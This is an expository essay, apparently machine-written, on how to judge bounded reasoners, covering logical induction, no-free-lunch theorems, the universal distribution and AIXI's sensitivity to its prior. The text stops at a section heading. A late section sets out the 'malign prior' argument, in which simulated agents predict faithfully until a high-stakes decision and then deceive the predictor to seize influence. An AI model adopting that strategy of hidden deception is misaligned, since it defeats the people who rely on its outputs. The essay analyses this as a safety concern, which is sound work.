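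Both existence theorems also use a weak definition of "nearly optimal". For questions of size n, the definition can allow large errors until the time limit reaches about 2^((log n)^c) steps, for some constant c. If n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is about 10^30 steps.

An estimator for one problem can sometimes solve another if questions from the second are translated into questions from the first, as in the proofs about bounded halting. Here an efficient program must also be able to take a translated question and sample the original questions that could have led to it. Otherwise, a rival estimator could use details of the original question that the translation left out. Some problems are complete for translations of this kind, including one for NP problems with samplable distributions. Whether that problem has an optimal estimator with hints of bounded length is an open question.

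### A string that may not be random

A pseudorandom generator shows how much an optimal estimate can depend on the distribution. Suppose the generator expands a 500-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string. With probability q, a source outputs the expansion of a random seed. Otherwise it outputs 1,000 truly random bits. The reasoner sees the string and has to estimate the probability that some seed produces it.

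This is a mathematical question with a definite answer, which anyone could find by trying all 2^500 seeds. At most one string in 2^500 comes from a seed, so a truly random string almost never does. The answer is therefore yes with probability almost exactly q.

Now suppose that no efficient test can tell the generator's strings from random ones. An efficient estimator P must then give nearly the same spread of estimates for both, so its expected squared error is approximately the average, over random strings, of

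q(1 − P)² + (1 − q)P² = (P − q)² + q(1 − q)

The best estimate is therefore about q for every string except rare ones, such as those whose answers the program has stored. Kosoy and Appel prove a similar result for a question based on a one-way function, where the best estimate is always 1/2.

The table gives the expected squared error of two constant estimates.

| Share of strings from the generator | Always 0.5 | Always 0.9 |
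|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

When q goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the best estimate for the same string goes from 50% to 90%, and the lowest possible error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, even though the reasoner hasn't become better at recognising the generator's strings. An evaluator who sees an error of 0.09 should therefore compare it with q(1 − q), the error of someone who knows only q.

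This is consistent with the result about changing the weights. Moving q from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the weight of the generator's strings by 1.8 and the weight of the others by 0.2. No efficient program can calculate these weights, because that would require telling the two kinds of string apart.

### Whether the estimate should depend on the source

The rational probability of a mathematical fact can depend on how someone came across it, because the probability describes what the reasoner can work out in the time available, and the source is part of what it knows. This holds even though a seed either produces the string or doesn't. A coin that has landed under a cup is also already heads or tails, and most people are happy to use what they know about the coin to guess which. Suppose q is 0.9. A reasoner that ignores the source and sells tickets for 50 cents that pay $1 when a seed exists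 will lose an average of 40 cents on each ticket.

People who disagree about a coin under a cup can settle the question by looking, but two reasoners who start from q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 can study the string for any feasible length of time and still disagree as much as before. They can come to agree only by learning about the source. For instance, after seeing 1,000 strings with known answers from a source with q = 0.9, both could usually estimate q to within about two percentage points.

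Sometimes there is no source to learn about. A mathematician who finds one string in an old notebook can't tell whether 50% or 90% is the right starting point, and Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't supply one. Dependence on q is expected when q describes questions the reasoner will actually face, but it is a defect when an evaluator makes up a value of q and then calls other estimates irrational.

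### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Logical induction replaces the distribution with a market. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical claim each day and must buy and sell at those prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process publishes proofs of more claims each day.

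A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell after seeing all the prices so far. Each day, we value its shares in every way consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most a polynomial in n, and the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

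Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk. By day 1,010 it has spent $505 on shares worth $1,010. Its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so the reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices, even when nobody ever proves the claims they buy. If someone has proved that at least one of two claims is true, and shares in them sell for 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares in each claim for $5 in total. The shares are worth at least $10, whichever claim is true.

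Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of proofs. Their algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them over time, and looks for prices at which this trader would not trade. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Without that rule, there might be no such price for a claim like "my price is below 50 cents", which would be true and worth buying below 50 cents but false and worth selling at 50 cents or above.

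*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, explains why logical inductors learn. If an efficient method can find a pattern in mathematics that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to make money, so the prices must eventually reflect every such pattern. For example, if an efficient program prints a list of provable claims, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

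When there is no pattern to find, the prices approach the frequency of true claims. Suppose each claim is that a certain very distant digit of π is a 7, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out digits that are more likely or less likely than others to be 7s. The price of each new claim then approaches 10 cents.

For the strings from the generator, the prices would approach the right answers instead of q. In these results, a fixed program without coin tosses produces the list of questions. If it made some of the strings with the generator, a trader could rerun the program and see which ones. The strings were hard to classify only because the source's coin tosses and seeds were secret.

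### Who chooses the questions and the traders

Garrabrant and colleagues' results apply to every list of questions that an efficient program can print, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to choose a list. But an evaluator measuring a reasoner's performance does have to choose one, and the order of the questions can determine the result.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the questions come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the questions in a group have the same answer, which depends on whether some distant digit of π is even. If nobody can predict these digits, 50% is the right estimate for each new group. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of the questions so far, so the share of true answers at that point is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. A reasoner who says 50% every time will look badly calibrated, while an evaluator who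 took one question from each group would probably find that about half were true. The order of the questions and the stopping point therefore partly determine how much each question counts, as a choice of distribution would.

A single claim belongs to many lists. For example, the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to a list of claims that it outputs 17 on various inputs, and to a list of claims that it outputs various numbers on input 32. A logical inductor's probabilities must eventually reflect the patterns in both lists. But on any particular day, the two patterns may support different probabilities for the claim, and the logical induction criterion doesn't determine which to use.

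The group of traders is also a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues allow traders with any polynomial running time, mostly for mathematical convenience. They note that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster. Someone also has to choose the axioms and how quickly the proofs appear.

### Promises and track records

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for decisions instead of prices. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, taking 0.6 seems sensible.

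The agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a rival program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent meets the standard if it satisfies two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the hypothesis's record falls without limit. The record is the total reward in these tests minus the total that the hypothesis promised.

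Suppose an agent chooses each round between a new, unpredictable digit of π and a guaranteed payment, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and predicts its exact value. Because its predictions are always correct, its record stays at zero and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least as high as the payment.

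Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit is worth 0.5 on average, so after 10,000 tests the hypothesis has a record of about +100, and the agent can't keep rejecting it either. Similar hypotheses with promises ever closer to 0.5 push the agent's estimates up to at least 0.5 when the payment is 0.3. When the payment is 0.6, the estimates are at least 0.6. The agent's average estimate is therefore at least 0.55, and it must earn that much to avoid overestimating, which it can do only by nearly always choosing the digit over 0.3 and the payment over 0.6. The agent could safely reject a hypothesis that promised 0.7 for the digit, because its record would fall by about 0.2 per test.

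The standard also works when a reward depends on the agent's own program. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. Always choosing A is the best the agent can do, although its regret is high because B would have given 1 every time. Oesterheld and colleagues count only the rewards the agent receives, so always choosing A meets their standard.

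Someone still has to choose the group of hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that it could contain all computable hypotheses, all three-layer neural networks or all programs of up to 8 megabytes. To meet the standard for every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit, an agent generally needs slightly more time than that limit.

The standard covers only the reward in the current round, so an agent can meet it while making its later choices worse. It also may not determine the result of a game, because two agents that meet it can settle into almost any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, these patterns include cooperation.

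Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality requires a distribution of environments, and the best program for that distribution is often hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general recipe for building agents that meet their standard, but the standard only requires agents to behave sensibly in the limit.

### What guarantees in the limit leave out

A guarantee in the limit doesn't restrict the reasoner's first million answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every false claim at 99 cents for a million days and still meet the criterion. They say that their algorithm learns "in a timely manner", meaning that from some point on, the price of the nth claim is close to the right value by day n. That point could come after any number of days. They describe the algorithm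 as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. An evaluator therefore can't use the theory to decide whether a reasoner with an hour to think should have done better.

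The method of Oesterheld and colleagues shows how long the wait can be. Their agent holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises but can't bid more than it owns. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows the winner's advice, and the winner collects the reward. The agent also pays small allowances to give every hypothesis a chance. In their example, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n.

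Suppose the winning bid is always at least 0.5. The thousandth hypothesis on the list can't win until its allowance adds up to 0.5, which takes about e^500,000 rounds, a number with more than 217,000 digits. The agent won't follow that hypothesis's advice before then, even if the advice is excellent.

Larger allowances shorten the wait but permit more overestimation. If hypothesis i gets an allowance of 1/(√n × i²) in round n, the thousandth hypothesis can bid 0.5 after about 60 billion rounds, but the limit on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds rises from 0.16% to 3.3% of the maximum reward. Whoever orders the list and sets the allowances decides which ideas the agent tries early, much as whoever sets the starting weights does for a reasoner with low regret.

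Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their theory can't give the odds for a single bet, such as one on Goldbach's conjecture, and argue that no theory can. Their theory requires an agent to learn to treat distant binary digits of π as even bets, but not to do so from the start.

Optimal estimators also have guarantees only in the limit, but their score is meaningful for a fixed number of questions. With 1,000 new questions from the distribution and the correct answers, an evaluator can measure the expected squared error to within about 0.04 with 95% confidence. The evaluator can't measure whether some other efficient program would do better. Kosoy and Appel note that proving an estimator optimal is likely to be difficult because it requires proving that no efficient program does better. In the string example, the conclusion depended on assuming that the generator was secure.

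An evaluator who has a deadline but no input distribution can compare the reasoner with a fixed group of forecasters. The earlier regret bound applies to squared error too, but only if someone finishes each calculation before the reasoner faces the next question. If the answers arrive years later, the reasoner can't learn from them in time, and the evaluator needs some other reason to trust the reasoner's early estimates.

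## Picking one neutral distribution: all inputs equal, or simpler ones likelier

An evaluator who wants an unbiased input distribution has two candidates that seem neutral. The uniform distribution makes every possibility equally likely. The universal distribution gives more probability to inputs that short programs can print, so it favours simple inputs but no particular subject. Theorems show a problem with each. If all possible patterns of answers are equally likely, every learner gets the same score. Under the universal distribution, an algorithm's average running time is as bad as its worst, up to a constant factor. Both distributions also depend on how someone chose to describe the inputs.

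### Why every learner scores 50%

Suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, and the right answer to each is yes or no. That makes eight possible rules, which we treat as equally likely. A learner finds out that the answer is yes for a and no for b, and has to predict c. Only two of the eight rules fit:

| Answer for a | Answer for b | Answer for c |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no |

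The two remaining rules are equally likely and disagree about c, so any prediction for c is right half the time. Any other pair of answers for a and b also leaves two such rules. A learner therefore scores 50% whether it copies the most common answer so far, does the opposite or tosses a coin.

The argument works for any number of inputs. If there are N and the learner has seen m of them, 2^(N − m) rules fit, and exactly half of those give the answer yes on any given unseen input. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a version of this no-free-lunch theorem that covers more than two possible answers and a range of losses. Any two learners have the same expected loss on inputs outside their training examples when that loss is averaged equally over all possible rules.

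Wolpert and William Macready proved a counterpart for search, which Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) describe in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*. A searcher tests points one at a time to find the one with the highest value, as a chemist might test mixtures to find the best drug. If every assignment of values to points is equally likely, a method that moves towards higher values finds the highest no sooner on average than one that moves towards lower values. The tie holds exactly when rearranging the same values among the points never changes how likely the assignment is, so the distribution doesn't have to be fully uniform.

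### What "all equally likely" assumes

Treating all rules as equally likely is a strong assumption about the world, because it makes every answer an independent toss of a fair coin. People who cite these theorems to argue that no learning or search method can be better than another in general are relying on that assumption. If it were true, a learner would have less than a one in 10^86 chance of getting at least 60% of 10,000 unseen yes-or-no questions right. Anyone who has seen a learner do this on real data has overwhelming evidence that the assumption is false for that data.

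Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald reply differently, arguing that the theorem is a problem only for a learner that works from data alone. Many standard methods also take a model, which is a set of rules to consider, and the user supplies a new one for each application. Such a method can have a guarantee relative to its model, as a PAC learner has relative to its class H, without averaging over all rules. This seems right, but the user still has to justify the model, which requires knowing something about the subject.

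An evaluator can also avoid the theorem by keeping the right answers fixed and making only the inputs uniform. This is what a uniform distribution usually means in average-case complexity. But it is then hard to say what counts as one input. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that average-case results are more sensitive than worst-case ones to how we encode inputs, because even duplicating an instance can change the distribution considerably.

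The effect can be large for graphs. A graph on 100 points has 4,950 possible links. If one evaluator makes every graph equally likely, each link is present with probability one half, and almost every graph has between 2,300 and 2,650 links. Suppose a second evaluator first picks the number of links, with every number equally likely, and then picks a graph with that many links, again with equal probability. About a fifth of the graphs drawn this way have fewer than 1,000 links. Both evaluators can say that they treated all cases alike, but an algorithm that is good at sparse graphs will do much better with the second.

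### Giving simple inputs more weight

The universal distribution gives an input x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The programs are written in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. A string of 1,000 zeros has a short program, which contains little more than the number 1,000, so its probability is about one in 100,000 if we ignore constants. A typical string of 1,000 random bits has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is at most about 2^(−1,000).

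Everitt and colleagues give several arguments for the universal distribution. If an unknown program produced the data, it is natural to treat programs evenly, and running random bits as a computer program gives nearly the same distribution. The universal distribution also agrees with Occam's razor. When a simple polynomial fits the first hundred observations, most people expect it to fit the next one too. The universal distribution supports that expectation, unlike the uniform distribution over rules.

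Its best-known property is that it dominates every distribution whose probabilities a program can calculate. Let P be such a distribution and L the length of a program that calculates it. As in the proof about bounded halting, data compression gives each x a code of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The program for P followed by this code is enough to print x, so up to a constant

K(x) ≤ L + log₂(1/P(x))

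and therefore

universal probability of x ≥ 2^(−L) × P(x)

If a computable distribution P takes 100 bits to describe, no input is more than about 10^30 times as likely under P as under the universal distribution. So no computable distribution can concentrate on inputs that have zero probability under the universal distribution.

This protection is weak because the earlier bound for distribution shift applies with Λ = 10^30. A reasoner would need an error rate of around 10^(−32) under the universal distribution to guarantee about 1% under P. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, add a bound in the other direction. For at least 99% of inputs drawn from P, the universal probability is at most 100 times P(x). They conclude that if we know only that an algorithm generated the inputs, an average under the universal distribution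 is "considerably more meaningful" than one under any other particular distribution, such as the uniform one.

### How the average turns into the worst case

The same paper contains the theorem that makes this average hard to use. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a version for algorithms that sometimes give wrong answers. Suppose A is an efficient algorithm for a problem that some program can solve, however slowly, and that for inputs of length n, A's errors have a total universal probability of at most 1/n³.

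1. If A is wrong on any input of length n, there is a first such input in alphabetical order. Call it x.
2. A short program can print x. It goes through the inputs of length n in order, compares A's answers with the right ones, and stops at the first difference. It needs about log n + 2 log log n bits to state n, and a fixed number of bits, c, for everything else.
3. The universal probability of x is therefore at least 2^(−c)/(n log² n). Considering only inputs of length n can't make it smaller.
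4. For large enough n, this is more than 1/n³, which contradicts the assumption. A is therefore never wrong on long inputs.

That leaves finitely many errors, which a designer can fix by storing the correct answers. An algorithm that does well enough on average under the universal distribution therefore gives an efficient algorithm that is right on every input.

Li and Vitanyi proved that, under the universal distribution, the average running time of any algorithm that always finishes is within a constant factor of its worst running time at every input length. The proof uses a second distribution, which assigns all the universal probability of inputs of length n to the slowest one. A program can approximate this second distribution, so the universal distribution dominates it. The slowest input therefore has at least a fixed share, 1/c, of the universal probability for its length, which makes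 the average running time at least 1/c of the worst.

The version of QuickSort that always splits around the first item is fast on average over random orderings. Under the universal distribution, however, its average time is proportional to n², because the sorted lists that slow it down are easy to describe. Li and Vitanyi think the universal average is closer to practice. They observe that real lists are often sorted or nearly sorted, and that programmers tend to choose other methods for this reason.

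An evaluator who turned to averages because the worst case seemed too pessimistic gains little from the universal distribution. In Yao's principle, an opponent picks the hardest distribution for one problem. The universal distribution is close to the hardest for every problem and algorithm at once, though nobody designed it to be hard, because it gives weight to every input with a short description, including one described as "the first input on which this algorithm fails".

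The constants limit how much the theorem implies about inputs of ordinary size. If c in the proof is 100 bits, step 4 doesn't apply until inputs reach about 6 × 10^16 bits, or eight petabytes. Li and Vitanyi note that the average is closest to the worst case when the bad inputs are easiest to describe. The theorem is therefore most relevant to algorithms that fail on simple inputs, such as sorted lists.

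### Searching and planning under the universal distribution

Everitt and colleagues adapt the proof to search. They first show that the universal distribution breaks the no-free-lunch tie if there are enough points. A function that is 1 at the first point and 0 elsewhere has a very short description. If the 1 is instead at a typical point out of a million, the description must include its position, which takes about 20 bits. It is therefore better to test easily described points first.

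But the advantage is small, because some simple functions are still hard to search. Everitt and colleagues call functions with a single 1 in a random place needle-in-a-haystack functions. On a million points, every method needs about 500,000 tests on average to find the needle. These functions are simple enough that the universal distribution gives them a fixed share of its weight, however many points there are. If that share is 1%, any method needs at least 5,000 tests on average over the whole distribution for a million points, and 5 million for a billion.

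Agents might have similar reasons to plan pessimistically, but this is an open question. A familiar rule for someone who can't put probabilities on outcomes is to choose the plan with the best worst case. An agent that used the universal distribution instead might choose much the same plans, since simple disasters would dominate its averages. That would justify the rule in terms of probability.

One obstacle is that Li and Vitanyi's theorem compares quantities that grow with the size of the input. If a plan's loss is always between 0 and 1, knowing that the average is at least 10^(−30) of the worst case is no reason for pessimism. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that their own theorem is uninformative for performance measures whose worst value stays bounded.

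### What a time limit restores

The program that prints the first failing input is short but slow. For inputs of 100 bits, it may have to try about 10^30 of them. If we count only programs that print an input in time polynomial in the input's length, the failing input may no longer have a short description, and the average no longer has to be about as bad as the worst case. A sorted list keeps its high probability, because a short program can print it quickly.

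Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, relate these distributions to samplable ones. One direction uses a simple sampler that picks a length n and a program length up to n, fills the program with random bits, runs it for the allowed time, and outputs the result if it has length n. The sampler produces each n-bit input x with at least about 1/n³ of x's time-bounded universal probability. For 100-bit inputs, its probability is therefore lower by a factor of at most about a million.

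The other direction requires assuming that certain problems are very hard for circuits. Under that assumption, every samplable distribution has a polynomial time limit at which the time-bounded version dominates it, up to a polynomial factor. So a problem that is easy on average under all the time-bounded versions is also easy on average under every samplable distribution. Bounded halting can stand in for samplable distributions only after translating one problem into another, a step the time-bounded versions don't need.

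Antunes and Fortnow also have a result that uses the quantities s and k from the outline of Hirahara's method. For an input x, s is the length of the shortest program that prints x quickly, and k is the length of the shortest program that prints x at all. Under the same assumption, a problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution exactly when, for every polynomial time limit used to define "quickly", some algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(O(s − k)), up to a polynomial factor.

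The time limit also makes the distribution usable in principle. No program can calculate the unrestricted version exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever stop. But someone has to choose the limit, and so decide how much computing power the source of the inputs has.

### Choosing the language

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language. The standard reply is that changing the language changes K by at most a constant (the invariance theorem). A program in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program.

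In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) invents a version of Python in which every character must appear ten times in a row, except in quoted text. Even the command "print" takes 50 characters. But a program can pass quoted text to a command that runs it as ordinary Python, so no program needs to be more than about 44 characters longer than it would be in ordinary Python. At eight bits a character, this constant is 352 bits, which could change the probability of an input by a factor of about 10^106.

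Even a smaller constant can rig a contest. Take reasoners F and C from the earlier example, where F wins if rare questions make up less than 5.4% of the total. The first five bits of a program can take 32 values. A designer could reserve 31 of them for printing common questions and use the last to signal that an ordinary program follows. Every ordinary program then grows by only five bits, which is negligible under the invariance theorem. But if the evaluator draws questions by running random programs, at most one in 32, or 3.1%, will be rare, so F wins. Reserving the same 31 values for rare questions would make C win by more than 60 points.

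For prediction, a bad choice of language does limited harm. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, when a predictor based on the universal distribution sees a sequence that some program prints, it makes at most a multiple of the shortest such program's length in wrong predictions. If the multiple is one, a language that adds 1,000 bits to that length can cause at most 1,000 extra mistakes. That is 0.1% of a million predictions, but the bound still allows all of the first 500 to be wrong.

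### Agents that never find out they are wrong

The harm has no such limit for agents, because an agent may never see the results of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior, which is a universal distribution over all computable environments, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence:

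score of a policy = sum over all environments of (universal probability of the environment) × (expected reward of the policy there)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The score is an average-case standard weighted by the universal distribution. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it and the evaluator use the same language.

Leike and Hutter construct two kinds of programming language that make AIXI behave badly. The first makes all policies tie for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Suppose the agent acts once, pressing a left or right button. For each environment, the language includes an equally likely copy with the buttons swapped, so both actions have the same expected reward. For a lifetime of m steps, each program begins with m bits that set the steps at which the buttons swap, and all 2^m patterns are equally likely. Whatever the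 agent does, the environment in effect receives random button presses. This recreates the no-free-lunch result inside a universal distribution. Leike and Hutter call the language unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime and the result fails if the lifetime increases.

The other kind, called a dogmatic prior, can make the agent follow almost any policy. The construction starts with a computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. It then adds an environment that behaves like the original universal mixture while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the new environment has a weight of 0.5 and the original mixture has a weight of 0.005, the new environment has 99% of their combined weight.

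While the agent keeps pressing left, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so no observation can change the 99% probability it gives the threat. Pressing right would bring a reward only if the threat is false, so its expected value is below 0.01. If the agent expects 0.02 from pressing left, it keeps doing so, even if pressing right would give a reward of 1 every time. The change from the original language makes every environment's program only about eight bits longer.

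With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's results in every environment can be arbitrarily close to those of a chosen policy. AIXI's Legg–Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the evaluator picks the right language. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". They also prove that for every policy, no other does at least as well in all computable environments and better in some, so comparing policies without weighting the environments rules none of them out.

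Leike and Hutter mention two changes that help an agent recover from a bad prior. One is extra exploration, so that the agent sometimes tests an action it believes is bad, and the other is optimism about actions it hasn't tried. But an evaluator still has to choose a language for the score. Researchers have looked for a natural choice, and Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight.

### Predictions that someone else may control

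Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal distribution could be dangerous even in a language that nobody rigged. Among the programs that predict some data, he suggests, are simulations of universes whose inhabitants have an interest in the prediction. The name "Solomonoff prior" in Xu's title refers to the universal distribution in its role as a starting point for prediction. Xu's account of the argument can be broken into six premises:

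1. Someone uses the universal distribution to predict data, such as what a person will type next, and makes important decisions on the basis of the predictions.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, because the distribution takes no account of running time. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, needs only a few bytes. Xu's rough estimate for a universe with intelligent life, including an instruction about which cell to read out, is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
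3. In some of these universes, beings with goals evolve and gain control over much of what happens.
4. They realise that their universe is simple enough to count in other people's predictions, and work out which of its cells a short program would probably read.
5. Some of them want to influence other universes. They make those cells match our data until an important decision, and then show whatever will make us act as they wish.
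6. Programs that simulate these beings are short enough, compared with honest programs for the same data, to have a substantial share of the weight.

The last premise may hold because an honest program must not only describe our universe but also specify where in it the data come from, and picking out one person's typing may take many bits. The program that simulates the beings doesn't need to contain this information, because they can work out where important predictions are likely to be made. Xu guesses that the beings gain a factor of a million to a billion, or 20 to 30 bits, by ignoring everyone who uses an unsuitable language. Concentrating on important decisions might gain them another 10 bits.

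If the dishonest program were 20 bits shorter overall, it would start with about a million times the weight of the honest one. That ratio stays the same as long as both predict the data correctly. This is similar to the case of the agent with the dogmatic prior, except that nobody would have added the troublesome hypothesis on purpose here.

Xu considers several objections. One is that a program that predicts well and then deceives seems more complicated than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program contains no instruction to deceive, only the laws of a universe whose inhabitants decide to do so. Another objection is that different groups of beings want different things, so their influence should cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe may outweigh the others in any given language, and that the groups could agree to take turns at random.

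It is more doubtful that the beings could control the output. They cannot observe which cells the program reads, and a simple instruction might start reading long before life appears. Xu reports Christiano's answer that honest programs have the same problem. A simple instruction is also unlikely to pick out a particular keyboard on Earth, and the beings only have to do better than programs that predict equally well. They could also try many possible outputs at once. But each attempt uses resources, and simulating other universes accurately enough to predict the decisions made in them could take more resources than the influence is worth.

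The bound on wrong predictions is somewhat reassuring, because a hypothesis that confidently predicts the wrong thing loses its weight. But the bound limits the number of mistakes, not the harm each one does. A few hundred mistakes in a million are harmless if every prediction matters equally, but a single mistake may be enough for the beings' purposes if that prediction decides what program a powerful computer will run.

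In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously after first rejecting it. The universal distribution contains no assumption that the predictor is a physical computer inside the universe it is predicting. A benign hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the observations come from a robot's camera and not, say, from the inside of a star. If the hypothesis instead involves beings who target decision-makers, that targeting already supplies most of this information.

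Wyeth still thinks the beings face many obstacles. Their universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power, and they have to care about universes they can never visit. Our universe has to be computable, and we have to be able to reason about them well enough for the threat to affect us. Moments simple enough to single out also become rarer over time, so a predictor that has passed many of them without interference should slowly come to assign interference a low probability. Wyeth guesses that the universal distribution probably isn't malign "in practice".

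Others think the problem isn't specific to this distribution. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that the universal distribution matters little to the argument and that a more general argument can replace it. According to a review published with Xu's post, three features are enough to create the problem: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the reasoner's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about who might be simulating it. If so, switching to another distribution that favours simplicity wouldn't remove the danger.

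One possible defence Xu discusses is the speed prior, which takes away one bit of weight each time a program's running time doubles. A program that simulates a universe for 10^30 steps therefore loses about 100 bits. This may not be enough if some beings evolve quickly, or if a fast program finds and runs another program that has goals of its own. The other defence is to choose the language at random, using historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. Beings who can't predict the language can't concentrate on the people who use it, so they lose the advantage of 20 to 30 bits. Xu notes that this could still fail if some beings can simulate history precisely, or if beings in different universes coordinate.

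## Taking the distribution from the reasoner's environment

The uniform and universal distributions don't depend on which inputs a particular reasoner faces. An evaluator can instead judge reasoners on the inputs they encounter. Those are the inputs on which mistakes matter, and the evaluator can often count them. But someone still has to decide what belongs to a reasoner's environment. In a long dispute among psychologists, that decision strongly affected whether people seemed to overestimate their own knowledge.

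### The best program for a machine and its environment

Russell and Subramanian make the environment part of the definition of a good program. Let M be a machine, E a probability distribution over environments and U a utility. V(l, M, E, U) is the average utility that results when M runs program l in environments drawn from E. A program is bounded optimal if it achieves

max V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that M can run

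Bounded optimality requires the best program rather than the best action in every position, so a bounded optimal chess program may blunder in some positions, provided no other program for the same computer does better on average. A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be bounded optimal. Finding one is hard, because even 1,000 bytes of program memory allow about 10^2,408 candidates.

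The definition is sensitive to the exact speed of the machine. One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a mail sorter that has to read the postcode on each letter in the time available. A larger recognition program is more accurate but slower, so a faster processor can change which program is best. They therefore also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it, in the average-case form, if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

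V(l, kM, Eₙ, U) ≥ V(l′, M, Eₙ, U)

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and Eₙ is the distribution restricted to environments of complexity n. The program may do worse than other programs on the same machine, as long as speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it match them.

No increase in speed removes the dependence on E, as the two sorting methods from the first section show. Suppose they are the only programs available, and utility is higher the sooner a list is sorted. MergeSort is faster on lists in random order. Ignoring constants, a machine 100 times as fast lets InsertionSort match it only up to about 1,000 items, and any other fixed speedup also fails on long enough lists. InsertionSort is faster on lists already in order, and no fixed speedup makes MergeSort as fast at every length. Each program is therefore asymptotically bounded optimal in one environment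 and not in the other. In the second environment, however, the difference is purely theoretical, because a machine 100 times as fast would let MergeSort match InsertionSort up to about 10^30 items.

A worst-case form replaces the average over Eₙ with the lowest utility in any environment of complexity n. This removes the weights, but someone still has to decide which environments count.

Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is desirable in real systems, and they expect little disagreement. The claim is hard to dispute when E describes the situations the system will meet. If the designer only guessed at E, the best program for E may be poor for its users. Russell and Subramanian also discuss how a system might learn a bounded optimal configuration from experience, which would make the designer's guess less important.

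Judging each reasoner in its own environment can also make comparisons misleading. Suppose surgeon A succeeds in 98% of routine operations and 80% of emergencies, while surgeon B succeeds in 99% and 85%. If 90% of A's operations are routine but only 30% of B's are, A succeeds in 96.2% of operations overall and B in 89.2%, although B is better at both kinds. To compare them fairly, an evaluator has to apply the same mix of operations to both, so at least one surgeon will be judged on a mix they don't face.

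### What psychologists count as the environment

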